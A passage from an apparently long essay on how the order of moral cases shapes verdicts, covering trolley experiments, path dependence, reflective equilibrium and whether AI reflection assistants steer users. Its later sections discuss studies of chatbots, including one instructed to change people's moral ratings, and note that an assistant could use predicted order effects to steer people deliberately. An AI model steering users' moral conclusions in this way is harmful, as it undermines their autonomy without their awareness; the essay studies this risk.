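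Lombrozo found an order effect even though participants had read both cases before judging either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found one among philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues, who could hardly have learned much from a short description of a familiar case. A defender of the learning reply could say that Push reminded the philosophers of a reason they already knew, but then it should also have reminded those who saw it second, and they should have wanted to revise their verdict on Switch.

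### Can a rational person end in different places?

The prediction that both orders should lead to the same view needs some defence, because one formal rule for changing beliefs can give different results in different orders. Horne and Livengood discuss this rule, Jeffrey conditionalization, which applies when someone is uncertain about the evidence itself. Its simplest form is

C_new(p) = C_old(p | e) × C_new(e) + C_old(p | not e) × C_new(not e)

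Let p be the claim that it is permissible to divert the trolley, and e the claim that one person's right not to be killed outweighs saving five. C is the person's confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1, and C(p | e) is her confidence in p supposing e is true. Suppose C(p | e) is 0.2 and C(p | not e) is 0.9.

If Push leaves her 80% confident in e, her confidence in p becomes

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.34

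If Switch then leaves her 30% confident in e, her confidence in p becomes

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.69

If she reads Switch first and the cases again leave her 30% and 80% confident in e, she ends at 0.34. She followed the rule in both orders but reached different conclusions.

But this happens because the example fixes how confident she is after each case, so the second case erases the effect of the first. If each case instead provided a fixed amount of evidence, with Push multiplying the odds in favour of e by four and Switch dividing them by four, she would start with even odds and return to them in either order. The example also implies that people should think worst of Switch when Push comes last, but in the trolley results they think worst of it when Push comes first.

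Sometimes the order is evidence. Horne and Livengood mention a child who sees her mother laugh and then scowl, which may mean something different from a scowl followed by a laugh. In an experiment that assigns orders at random, the order carries no such information, although participants might think it does. A person talking with an AI system might take its choice of first case as a hint about which case matters most.

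Horne and Livengood also argue that if every kind of sensitivity to order made a judgment unreliable, people would have to distrust perception, memory, testimony and careful reasoning too. They cite, among other research, studies of order effects in taste tests and judgments of duration. Their point is a good reason to reject the sweeping version of the argument. It matters less for Switch, because people can check a judgment of duration against a clock but have no comparable way to check a moral verdict, which makes a large order effect harder to correct.

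### What would separate learning from distortion?

A better experiment would give two groups both cases in opposite orders, ask for final verdicts only after people had considered the cases together, and test them again some days later in a new order. If the groups agreed at the end and kept their shared view, learning would be the natural explanation. If the gap between the groups remained, or if people changed their verdicts with the new order, distortion would be more likely. Persistence alone would not show learning, since people can remember a distorted verdict and repeat it.

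Researchers should also ask people what the first case taught them, then give that reason to a group that has not seen the case. If the case works by supplying the reason, the reason alone should have a similar effect. In one of the lifeboat studies, which ran a similar test, jurors convicted more often after judging the case in which the sailors drew lots, but a prosecutor's remark that drawing lots would have been fairer had no reliable effect. This counts against a simple version of the learning reply, though jurors may discount what a prosecutor tells them, and a full example may convey more than one sentence can.

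If people did learn something, it might still be false. Push might lead a person to notice a right she had overlooked in Switch, or to treat a side effect as if it were a means. Either could produce a stable verdict, and we would need moral argument to decide between them.

### Are judgments about relevance steadier?

Another reply limits the argument to overall verdicts. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought people could know that keeping a promise counts in favour of an action and that harming someone counts against it, but not what they ought to do after weighing everything. Philip Stratton-Lake suggested in 2014 that order would not affect judgments about what counts for or against an action. People might disagree about diverting the trolley, but surely they would all agree that saving five people counts in favour of it.

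Andow's three order experiments, described earlier, tested this prediction. He found no consistent evidence of large effects and cautiously concluded that critics now have to show that judgments about relevance are unstable. His data support intuitionists less than this conclusion suggests. In the third experiment, participants who read Push first agreed less that saving five lives counts in favour of diverting the trolley. This drop was about as large as the drop in the Italian law students' approval of Switch when they read Push first.

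In the same experiment, as many as 25% of people gave answers that seemed inconsistent, such as saying that a death counted against the action in one case but not in the other. Some may have misunderstood the question. Dabbagh, in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, reran two of Andow's experiments with clearer questions and reported much higher agreement, which he considers good news for intuitionists.

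Even perfect agreement about which considerations are relevant would leave part of a person's moral view open to order effects. The woman could be certain that five lives count for diverting the trolley and one death counts against it, and still find that her verdict depends on which case she read first. Order would then affect how she weighs the two considerations, and Ross's intuitionism gives her no self-evident principle for weighing them.

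### Is a case considered alone a neutral baseline?

The verdict on a case seen alone or first is a convenient baseline for an experiment, but it isn't necessarily the person's real view. Someone who reads only Switch can compare it only with what she happens to remember or imagine.

Sager and colleagues found that comparison can reverse a moral ranking. Their six studies, with 719 participants, involved two actions: killing one person directly to save many others, and killing one indirectly to save only a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they judged the actions separately, but the indirect killing as worse when they judged them together. Perhaps people find it easier to appreciate the number of lives saved when they can compare it with another number. That could make the joint judgment better informed, but it could also lead people to give the numbers too much weight because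 they are the easiest thing to compare.

Two contrary verdicts cannot both be right, whichever context is better, so Sinnott-Armstrong's argument doesn't need a neutral baseline. But a person who wants to correct for order needs one, or at least a reason to prefer one context. An assistant that always prefers her latest answer assumes that she learned something along the way, and one that treats her first answer as her true opinion and later changes as distortion rules out that possibility.

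The same difficulty may affect a whole field. In *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, Otsuka (2008) conjectured that Thomson had influenced philosophers' views of Loop. He suggested that they might have condemned diverting the trolley in looping cases if they had first met his own Loop-Bridge case alongside the footbridge. He cited his classroom vote and Marc Hauser's online Moral Sense Test, where people split evenly over a case very similar to Loop. Otsuka explained in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post that Hauser's figures came only from the first case each person saw, so no earlier case in the test could have influenced their answers.

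The even split fits Otsuka's conjecture, and so does the finding that more people accept Loop after Switch than after a case like Push. But philosophers have spent years arguing about Loop, and may have been persuaded by the arguments. To separate the two explanations, someone could teach two groups of students the same arguments but show each group a different case before Loop, then compare their views at the end of the course. If the groups still disagreed, the order in which the literature introduced the cases would be a plausible reason for the philosophers' consensus. Even then, philosophers could not use Hauser's figures to decide which verdict to adopt instead, because people who saw the looping case first were evenly divided.

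## Does longer reflection reach the same end by every route?

Longer reflection can correct order effects, but different routes may still end in different moral views. A process is path-dependent if its end point depends on the order of its steps. Moral reflection can be path-dependent even if reading one case never changes how a person reacts to another, because the beliefs she has already accepted can limit which ones she accepts next.

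### Three claims that cannot all be true

Suppose a woman is inclined to accept three claims:

1. Diverting the trolley in Switch is permissible.
2. Pushing the man in Push is wrong.
3. No moral difference separates the two actions, so either both are permissible or both are wrong.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot. She considers them one at a time and accepts each unless it contradicts those she has already accepted. She therefore always accepts the first two she considers and rejects the third.

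| Order | Claim she rejects | Her final view |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | Diverting is permissible and pushing is wrong |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 | Diverting is permissible and pushing is wrong |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | Both are permissible |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | Both are permissible |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | Both are wrong |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | Both are wrong |

She starts with the same inclinations in every row and makes no logical mistake along the way. In the trolley experiments, by contrast, people who had read Push became less inclined to approve of Switch. A case may change a real person's inclinations, and her earlier commitments may then determine which ones she can keep.

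### When does the order of decisions matter?

Christian List (2004) proved in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* that the outcome of such a sequence can depend on the order if and only if the person or group deciding violates certain standards of rationality. List (2002), a working paper with the same title, sets out the procedure. A person begins with an initial disposition on each claim, meaning the verdict she would give if she considered it alone. She then takes the claims in some order. If those she has already accepted imply an answer, she gives that answer, and otherwise she follows her disposition. List calls this rule priority to the past.

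He distinguishes two kinds of path dependence. In the strong kind, one order leads her to accept a claim and another leads her to accept its opposite, as in the table. This can happen exactly when the claims she is initially disposed to accept cannot all be true. Everything she accepts under the rule follows from those claims, so if they are consistent, no two orders can lead her to opposite conclusions. If they are inconsistent and she starts with a smallest group of them that conflicts, she rejects whichever member of the group comes last, although she would have accepted it if it had come first.

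In the weak kind, the outcomes differ without contradicting each other. This happens when her dispositions are consistent but she has overlooked something they imply. Suppose she accepts claims 1 and 3 and has no opinion about Push. If she considers Push first, she leaves the question open, but if she considers it last, she has to conclude that pushing is permissible.

A group's verdicts can be path-dependent even if every member is consistent. Suppose three claims can't all be true, and one member accepts only claims 1 and 2, another only 1 and 3, and the last only 2 and 3. Each claim has a majority of two to one. If the group votes on the claims in turn and treats earlier votes as binding, it will accept the first two and reject the last, whatever the order. List proves that a group using this rule cannot rule out path dependence if it allows its members any consistent views, counts them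 equally and reaches a verdict on every claim.

Path dependence also gives power to whoever sets the order. In List's example, a government that first commits itself to low taxes must later reject spending it would have approved if spending had come up first. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, use the model to explain why the way a question is presented affects an individual's choice. In their account, a person settles a main question by first considering several background questions, and the presentation affects the order in which she considers them. It changes her answer if her dispositions conflict in the way the model describes.

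### What if she can change her mind?

Priority to the past is a strange rule for private moral reflection. List thinks it most plausible when earlier claims deserve more weight, or when someone has an outside reason to honour earlier decisions, such as legal precedent or the difficulty of reversing them. A woman thinking about trolley problems has no such reason to protect the first claim she accepted.

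But her final view can still depend on the order even if she can revise earlier claims. Suppose she always accepts the newest claim and, if it creates a conflict, gives up the oldest. She then loses whichever claim she considered first, so the six orders still lead to three different views, two orders to each.

Order stops mattering if she uses something else, such as her confidence in each claim, to decide which one to give up. Suppose her confidence is 0.9 that pushing is wrong, 0.7 that diverting is permissible and 0.6 that there is no moral difference between them. If she always gives up the claim she trusts least, she rejects the third in all six orders. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes someone in this position, Giovanni, who thinks that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that he may buy a suit instead of paying to save a distant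 child, and that these cases do not differ morally. If he had to give up one of these beliefs, he would give up the last.

This solution works only if the order of the cases doesn't affect her confidence. If reading Push first lowers her confidence in diverting the trolley from 0.7 to 0.55, she gives up that verdict instead, concludes that both actions are wrong, and accepts a different principle.

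Even with fixed confidence, she may have to go back to claims she has rejected. Take three new claims, from least to most trusted:

- Diverting the trolley is permissible in Loop, where the death of the person on the track is a means of saving the five.
- Nobody may ever kill one person as a means of saving others.
- Killing one person would be permissible if it were the only way to save a million.

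The principle in the middle conflicts with the other two claims, which are compatible with each other. If she takes the claims in this order, she gives up her verdict on Loop because of the principle, then gives up the principle because of the case of the million. Nothing she still believes counts against that verdict, but she has already rejected it. In the reverse order, she rejects the principle before she gets to Loop, so she keeps her verdict. The two routes lead to the same view only if, on the first, she returns to Loop after giving up the principle.

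### Formal models of reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium is supposed to involve this kind of back and forth. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021), Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun turned the idea into a computer model. A simulated agent starts with a set of commitments and looks for a theory that fits them well and is systematic, meaning that it explains a lot with few principles. It then adjusts the commitments to fit the theory better without moving too far from the original ones. These two steps alternate until neither produces a change.

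In the model, the agent weighs all its commitments together at each step, so a case does not count for more because it came up earlier. The order in which a person met the cases can still matter if it influenced her starting commitments. The result also depends on how much weight the agent gives to each aim. For the woman with the original three claims, a high weight on simplicity favours treating Switch and Push alike, while a high weight on her starting verdicts favours treating them differently.

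In *Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?* (2023), Andreas Freivogel used a model of reflective equilibrium to simulate agents with different starting views. The process increased agreement among them but did not bring them all to a single end point. He concluded that more than one view can be justified without every view being equally good.

These simulations are useful evidence against the idea that mutual adjustment must remove the influence of the starting point. They are weaker evidence about people, because the agents consider a small, fixed set of sentences and reason with perfect logic. People overlook implications, forget arguments and keep meeting new ones, so order can influence them at more points, though they also have more chances to abandon a view they adopted too early.

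### What would an ideal version of you value?

The possibility that reflection has several end points is especially awkward for the theory Carlsmith calls idealizing subjectivism. The theory says that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after some ideal process, such as learning all the relevant facts and thinking them through. It explains how people can be wrong about what to value without supposing that values exist independently of anyone's attitudes.

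If there is an independent moral truth and two routes lead to opposite verdicts, at least one route has led to the wrong verdict. An idealizing subjectivist can't say this as easily, because in her theory the ideal process makes the verdict it reaches correct. If two equally ideal processes reach opposite verdicts, she seems to have either two correct answers or none.

In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky identifies what is right with a very large computation that includes people's present values and the arguments that would change their minds. On his view, two people arguing about morality are comparing their guesses about what they would believe if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. He adds that their views might or might not be much closer then than they are now.

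In 2004 he had proposed using such an extrapolation to guide a powerful AI. Under his plan, called coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would try to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where these extrapolated wishes strongly agreed.

In a 2008 discussion of Yudkowsky's posts, a reader called Marcello objected that the extrapolation might not give a coherent answer even for one person. A person's mood when she hears an argument, or other chance circumstances, could influence whether she comes to trust it. The arguments she trusts then affect how she judges later ones, so a small early difference could grow. The order of the arguments is one circumstance that could cause such a difference.

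Yudkowsky replied that an AI should act where the results agree and hold back where they do not. Another reader accepted that slightly different versions of the process might produce different results, but thought that the result of a randomly chosen version would still be very good. Both replies address how to handle divergence, but neither shows that it would be small. If the results agreed on very few questions, Yudkowsky's AI could do very little.

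Carlsmith points out that a person who eventually learns every fact, reads every book and has every experience might still end up with very different values if she took them in another order. In ordinary life, people's values often depend on chance in this way. Someone meets a partner who loves the Stoics, moves to another state with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. A different first meeting could have led to different values, and Carlsmith suspects that some of this contingency might remain in a more ideal process of reflection.

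It is also hard to say which influences an ideal process should include. In another of his examples, an altruist learns that a certain novel would turn her into an egoist, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. She considers this brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would think she had learned a better way to live. She can't settle this by asking what she would think after ideal reflection, because she first has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel.

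Someone choosing how to reflect might rely on her present preferences, but she may be torn about how to reflect as well as about what to value. Carlsmith imagines someone whose choice of procedure depends on the weather, his breakfast or the order in which he has read certain books. She might instead choose the procedure that her ideal self would approve of, but this is circular, and many bad procedures would pass the test, since a process that brainwashed her could easily leave her convinced that it had helped her see the truth.

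### Too many ideal selves

A person may therefore have many ideal selves, all fully informed and free of logical errors, who disagree about what she should do. One version of the woman in the trolley example might become committed to the Doctrine of the Double Effect, while another decides that only the number of deaths counts. Each can explain where she thinks the other went wrong. In 1995 the philosopher Connie Rosati raised the related problem that it may be impossible to combine what a person would learn from very different lives into one point of view that could compare those lives.

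The actual woman could follow the ideal self who most resembles her, but several might be equally close. Resemblance is also an odd reason to prefer one, since the point of imagining an ideal self was to correct her present mistakes. She could instead let her ideal selves vote, but Carlsmith notes that she would then need to choose a voting procedure. List's result adds another difficulty. Even if each self is consistent, the group's conclusions can depend on the order in which it votes on connected claims.

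Carlsmith suggests that a person should treat her possible selves as advisers and take responsibility for choosing among them. Their disagreement is then less troubling, because she no longer expects them to reveal a single correct answer. But her choice can still depend on order, because she has to make it after hearing from some advisers and before hearing from others.

### The case for convergence

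Moral realists, who think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes about them, have a reason to expect reflection to converge. If careful thought tends to bring people closer to the truth, it should also bring people who start in different places closer to each other. But realism alone does not guarantee convergence. In a reply to a reader, Carlsmith distinguishes a version of realism in which ideal reflection always leads to the truth from one in which it sometimes doesn't. Only the first implies that every ideal route ends in the same place.

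Convergence does not require realism either. Yudkowsky hopes for it because human minds are similar. If three people find a pie, all of them will think of dividing it into equal thirds, and he thinks that shared intuitions about symmetry and simplicity could resolve many disagreements that now seem to be about basic values. One person should be even more likely to reach the same view by two different routes, since she would start both with the same brain and upbringing. Several readers of his post doubted that people's values are similar enough for them to agree in the end, but even if people never agreed with each other, each could still reach the same view by every route.

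A second argument is that people correct themselves. They can reconsider an argument they misjudged because they were tired, or readopt a verdict they gave up too early, as in the Loop example. One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested moving in small steps, with the person approving each step before taking the next. That would protect her from sudden changes like the one the egoist novel produces. But two series of small steps can still lead to different conclusions, and the same reader thought that different ways of idealizing a person could weigh her conflicting desires differently.

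The AI researcher Nate Soares is more optimistic in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (Soares, 2022). He argues that anyone with the power to shape the long-term future should hand it over to a process that allows for moral growth, rather than fix today's values in place. According to Soares, researchers who work on this often say that the outcome should not depend on who is in charge. They expect a "path-independent attractor-well", meaning that many different starting points lead to the same outcome. Soares guesses that extrapolating his own wishes would give much the same result as extrapolating everybody's.

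A reader objected that reflection has many such basins for almost any person or group, and that there is no neutral way to choose where to start. A defender of Soares replied that human brains are very similar and that people have already come to agree on much of morality. He expected agreement on whether slavery is wrong, and much less on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla. He thought the second kind of disagreement mattered little because people can live differently.

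Many societies that once accepted slavery now agree that it is wrong, which is some evidence that reflection converges. But these societies did not reflect independently, because they influenced each other through trade, war, books and pressure. Their agreement does not show that societies with no contact would have reached the same view.

The ice cream example is too easy, because many moral questions are more like Switch. Thoughtful people still disagree about whether someone may kill one person to save five, and a society cannot always let each person follow her own answer. Each added question can also multiply the possible end points. Ten unrelated conflicts like the one between the three claims, each with three ways to resolve it, would allow 3^10, or 59,049, combinations of answers. But moral questions are usually connected, so a principle that settles one will often settle others.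 This reduces the number of possible end points but makes the choice of principle more important.

The most convincing claim for convergence is limited. Carlsmith thinks none of his plausible ideal selves would devote their lives to eating bricks or torturing cats, even if they disagreed about much else. He also thinks his present self might reasonably prefer the world any of them would create to the one he would create without further reflection. Reflection can therefore be worth doing even if it has several possible end points. Whether the remaining differences matter depends on the question. If someone is deciding whether to accept the Doctrine of the Double Effect, the end points may differ on whether she should.

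### From a few minutes to several years

The short trolley experiments show that order can change a starting point. They say much less about whether the change lasts. When Wiegmann, Lippold and Grigull let people revise their first rating, about 60% of the 1.43-point gap for Switch remained. If people closed the same share of the gap each time they returned to the cases, only about 0.11 points would be left after five rounds:

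1.43 × 0.6^5 ≈ 0.11

But the second round might not work like the first. People may use the first round to make all the corrections they are willing to make, or they may adopt a principle that fits their verdicts and then stop reconsidering them. Participants had only one chance to revise, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

Order still affected professional philosophers' verdicts on Switch after years of thinking, but in the 2015 study it had no detectable effect on whether they endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect. Perhaps principles become more settled over time than verdicts do. That would not show that the philosophers reached their principles independently of order, because the researchers controlled only the order of cases in the survey, not the order in which the philosophers first encountered those cases as students.

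None of the order experiments described so far tested people again months or years later. A longer study could randomly assign people an order and compare their principles after a year of reading and discussion. A remaining difference between the groups would be good evidence of path dependence, but the lack of one would be harder to interpret, because after the first week each participant would follow a separate route, reading different books and talking to different people. Both groups could end up with the same mixture of views even though many individuals would have reached a different view by another route.

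## Can an AI choose the sequence without steering the conclusion?

An AI system can choose an order of cases without trying to lead anyone to a particular conclusion, but for some people and some questions, any order will affect what they conclude. It is unclear how often this happens in real conversations. Researchers have tested chatbots that persuade people and chatbots that try to stay neutral, but none of the studies described below varied only the order of a chatbot's questions.

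### The argument that choosing an order means steering

The argument has three premises:

1. A person who considers several cases must come to them in some order.
2. For some people and some cases, the order changes the verdict.
3. The reflection assistant sets the order.

If all three are true, the assistant's choice of order partly determines what those people conclude about those cases. This is steering, even if the assistant's designers have no conclusion in mind.

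The first premise is hard to deny. An assistant could discuss only one case, but it would still have to choose that case, and the user would have nothing to compare it with. The user can also return to an earlier case, but she then judges it after seeing the others. The premise leaves out that the conversation is part of a longer sequence. Someone who studied the trolley problem at university met the cases in an order her lecturer chose, and the assistant controls only what she considers now. That might reduce the assistant's influence, although order effects were about as large among philosophers who already knew the cases as among those who did not.

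Verdicts on Switch support the second premise well. But people who worry about steering usually care about the view a person holds after thinking a case through, not her first verdict on it. The evidence about final views is weaker. People who could revise their ratings closed part of the gap between the two orders, and the effect on philosophers' principles did not replicate. The argument is therefore more convincing for a ten-minute conversation than for a year of reflection.

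The third premise, as stated, is too simple. In the assistant that Lara and Deckers proposed, the user starts every exchange, and in any chatbot conversation she can change the subject by asking a question. The developers, rather than the model, may also have set the order of the cases in advance. A user who picks cases from a menu has more control, but she picks before she knows how one case will affect her view of the next. Because control over the order is usually shared, the argument shows only that the assistant's choice partly determines the conclusion.

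### What if only some cases are labile?

The argument does not show that an assistant steers every conversation. A user who considers only Push and the surgeon who kills for organs will probably condemn both in either order. But people are more likely to want help with questions they find difficult, and order may matter most for those. In Wright's experiment, order had more influence on judgments people were less confident about.

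The risk also grows with the number of questions. Suppose order decides a person's answer to one question in ten, which is an invented figure, and the questions are unrelated. After ten questions, the chance that order has decided at least one of her answers is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

The affected answer may be unimportant. But it may also decide which principle she accepts, and through it her answers to other questions.

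A popular assistant could also shift public opinion. Lecturers who teach the trolley problem presumably don't all start with the same case, so any order effects pull their students in different directions. But if an assistant with millions of users always starts with Push, any order effects pull its users in the same direction. Public approval of diverting the trolley could then fall, even if most users' verdicts stayed the same.

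### Four standards for an assistant

A developer who promises not to steer users could be promising at least four different things. The argument rules out keeping some of these promises, but not all of them.

| Standard | What it requires | Does the argument defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral aims | The assistant does not choose an order to produce a particular conclusion. | No |
| Foresight | The assistant avoids any influence on the conclusion that it can foresee. | Yes, where every available order has a foreseeable influence |
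| Robustness | The user would reach the same conclusion in a different order. | Yes, for the people and cases in the second premise |
| Endorsement | The user accepts the order after learning about its influence. | No |

Neutral aims are the easiest standard to write into a chatbot's instructions, but a chatbot that meets this standard can still steer the conclusion. An assistant that presents cases alphabetically has no aim in ordering them, yet it puts Push before Switch and will probably lower approval of Switch. Broader guidelines for AI can have the same gap. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI systems for democratic discussion should preserve people's autonomy, and that a system violates this principle if it distorts information people need, secretly limits what they can do, or pressures them towards a conclusion. An order effect can occur without any of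 these.

A stricter standard would require the assistant to avoid any influence it can foresee. A developer who has read the trolley experiments knows that presenting Push first lowers ratings of Switch, and could start with Switch to avoid this. But that removes the influence only if people's verdict on Switch alone is the right baseline, which is doubtful if Push can teach them something relevant. If neither order is neutral, the assistant can't discuss both cases without a foreseeable influence. It can meet a weaker standard by not choosing an order for its predicted effect and by taking reasonable steps to reduce that effect. A drawback is that an assistant that can predict each order's effect could also use the prediction to steer people deliberately.

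Robustness comes closest to what people worried about steering want, but the second premise rules it out more directly than any other standard. It fails only for people whose conclusions depend on order, but neither they nor the assistant can tell who they are. Developers can only estimate how many there are by comparing groups of users. Robustness is also not enough, because a chatbot that talked every user into thinking only the numbers count would produce the same conclusion in every order.

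A user can meet the endorsement standard even if order influenced her. She might learn that starting with Push made her stricter about Switch and think this was a good way to start, because Push showed her what was at stake. But she might have endorsed the other order too. If she had started with Switch, she could have said that it was sensible to begin with the less upsetting case. If so, her approval doesn't help her decide which conclusion to trust.

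Order may even affect whether a procedure seems fair. Enríquez and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Chen and others in which participants felt better represented, and thought the procedure was fairer, when the comments they read went from views similar to their own to different ones. An assistant could therefore choose an order that makes users more likely to endorse it.

No single standard is sufficient. It seems reasonable to require every assistant to have neutral aims, and to measure robustness to question order across its users, since no developer can guarantee it for every individual user.

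### When each answer determines the next question

Many chatbots use adaptive questioning, in which each answer helps determine the next question. This makes a conversation more relevant to the user but order effects harder to detect.

One reason is that there is no short list for anyone to check. If an assistant asks five yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, a reviewer can read all five. If each answer leads to a different next question, the developers may need as many as

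1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31

questions, and there are 32 possible conversations, of which each user sees one. A language model doesn't even have a list of 31 questions, because it writes each one during the conversation, and users answer in their own words.

Adaptive questioning also prevents a simple comparison between users. Suppose people who discussed Push early end up rejecting more killings than people who discussed it late. The early discussion might have made them stricter, or the assistant might have raised Push early because they already sounded strict. Assigning the order at random would separate these explanations, but an adaptive assistant chooses the order to suit the person.

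Finally, a small order effect can change what the rest of the conversation is about. If the woman from the opening example judges Switch first, the assistant will probably ask why she accepts it but rejects Push, and she may arrive at the Doctrine of the Double Effect. If she judges Push first and condemns both actions, that question doesn't apply, so the assistant may ask whether it would be wrong to kill one person to save a million. After ten questions, the two conversations may have few cases or arguments in common.

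A reader of either transcript might find nothing wrong with it, since every question would be a fair response to the previous answer. Seeing the influence requires comparing the two conversations, and the user has only one of them.

### A chatbot with neutral instructions

Li and colleagues tested an adaptive chatbot called the AI Reflector with 1,173 people in the United States. Each participant read a short factual introduction to one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, or ending federal funding for public broadcasters. They rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7. For the next seven minutes, some discussed it with the chatbot, some wrote about it alone, and some watched an unrelated video. All participants then rated the policy again, discussed it by text in groups of three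 for ten minutes, and gave a final rating.

The chatbot has detailed instructions meant to keep its aims neutral. It must not argue for or against the policy, praise or criticize the user's position, or try to make that position less extreme. It should help users explain their view, separate what they know from what they assume, and understand how someone might disagree. The people who wrote alone answered three fixed questions on the same subjects.

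The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the chatbot improved the group discussions. They had a language model score the messages for qualities such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments, and the scores showed a small to moderate improvement. The researchers also measured how much people changed their minds.

| Measure | AI Reflector | Writing alone | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the group discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
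| Moved between "for", "neutral" and "against" before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average size of change before the discussion | 0.42 points | 0.30 points | 0.24 points |
| Average size of change over the whole experiment | 0.73 points | 0.76 points | 0.79 points |

The chatbot seems to have made people reconsider sooner, but the total amount and average direction of change were about the same in all three groups. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer people. They also warn that even a carefully neutral chatbot could subtly steer people, and call for published instructions and further audits.

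The result is some evidence against a strong bias in one direction, but weaker evidence against steering in general, because shifts in opposite directions would cancel out in the average. The final ratings also came after a discussion with two other people. Someone who uses an assistant for private reflection might stop before that discussion, and at that stage the chatbot's users had changed their opinions the most.

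A change in rating is also hard to interpret. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who moves towards the middle of a scale after talking to an AI may have reconsidered, but may also be tired or deferring to the AI.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of questions affected whether people noticed gaps in their own knowledge. Everyone who wrote alone had to consider what they did not know about the policy, and 41.7% admitted a gap. The chatbot chose when to bring this up, and only 21.5% of its users admitted one. Chatbot users who admitted a gap later rated their understanding of the policy at 4.20 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.08 for those who did not. These comparisons do not prove that the question caused the difference, because people who admitted a gap may have known less to begin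 with. But they fit the idea that an adaptive assistant can influence people by what it leaves out.

One conversation about Medicaid shows how much freedom a neutral chatbot has in choosing what to ask. The user supported the work requirement because they thought people who receive help should contribute to society. When the user remarked that health is a source of wealth, the chatbot asked how that fitted with the principle, since people may need to be healthy before they can work. The user said the question seemed "somewhat circular", and moved from 5 to 4 on the agreement scale after the group discussion. The question was relevant and neutral. Asking who should pay for the care of people who can work but refuse to would have been equally neutral, and might have led the user to think about something else.

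Reflection without a chatbot can also influence opinions. People who wrote alone took slightly more extreme positions afterwards than people who watched the video (d = 0.14). In a 2025 study, Enríquez and colleagues found the opposite when a chatbot asked users to give arguments for their own views without adding any information. Those users became less extreme, and they felt as much in control as people in the other conditions. The two studies differ in too many ways for us to explain the contrast, but both found that prompts with no stated position can move opinions in a particular direction.

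### A chatbot told to change people's minds

A persuasive chatbot differs because it is instructed to aim for a particular conclusion. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated, from 1 to 9, how immoral various actions were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. They discussed four others with a second chatbot, in conversations unrelated to morality.

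Ratings that the chatbot tried to raise rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 straight after the conversation and 4.7 about two weeks later. Ratings it tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then 6.8. Ratings of the scenarios from the other conversations hardly changed. The increase is less certain than the decrease, because only 26 people had a low enough starting rating and completed the follow-up. The researchers say the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the change between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant.

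This chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, but some of that shift might also have happened without it, because unusually high or low ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them. The average for the control scenarios does not rule this out, because it combines high ratings, which would fall, with low ones, which would rise. The researchers report that additional analyses excluded this explanation.

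The experiment is evidence that a short conversation can change moral ratings for at least two weeks if the chatbot is trying to change them. It didn't test whether neutral questions about the scenarios do the same, because the control conversations were not about morality. The persuasive chatbot differed from the control in its arguments and goals as well as the order of its topics, so we can't tell from the results how much order contributed.

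Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. The researchers conclude that people were unaware of the attempt to influence them, but someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for a position and still find it no more convincing than another. The ratings suggest that asking users what they think of an assistant is a poor way to find out whether it has influenced them. In the AI Reflector experiment, most users thought the chatbot was neutral and felt in control of the conversation, which is encouraging but does not show whether its choice of questions affected their views.

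### A fixed sequence of stages

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues take a different approach with CONSIDER, a prototype for discussing highly divisive issues such as abortion and immigration. They do not want to move users towards the middle, because they think people can disagree reasonably about such issues. Their goal is for users to understand their own values better by discussing them with an AI that defends an opposing view. The conversation always has five stages:

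1. The user chooses a topic and a specific question within it.
2. The AI asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for her to confirm or correct.
3. A separate AI agent uses the summary to write a profile of someone who disagrees with her.
4. Another agent argues from that profile, while also asking her to clarify her reasoning.
5. Further agents analyse the conversation and show her where the two sides agreed and disagreed.

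Anyone can read this outline and see that the user's own view comes before the opposing one, which makes the influence of the main sequence easier to study than in a fully adaptive conversation. But the agent in the fourth stage still chooses which points to raise first, so part of the order remains hidden.

The researchers start with the user's view because they think she is unlikely to learn much from a challenge before she has worked out what she believes. This is plausible, but the order could still affect her conclusion. Stating and confirming her position might make her more committed to it, while the belief-adjustment model predicts that opposing arguments will have more influence if they come last. The researchers themselves list the risk that disagreement will strengthen people's existing convictions.

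Writing the opposing profile before the debate is a useful safeguard because the AI might otherwise gradually adapt the opposing view to the user's wording and end up defending a weak version. Having the user confirm her own summary is a more limited safeguard. She can correct mistakes, but the researchers worry that frequent users will adopt the system's way of describing their values. She also can't learn from it what she would have said if she had read the opposing view first.

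Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026 and helped identify its risks. The researchers have not yet tested whether CONSIDER helps people understand their values or changes their conclusions, so no evidence shows whether its sequence is better than another.

### Do language models have order effects too?

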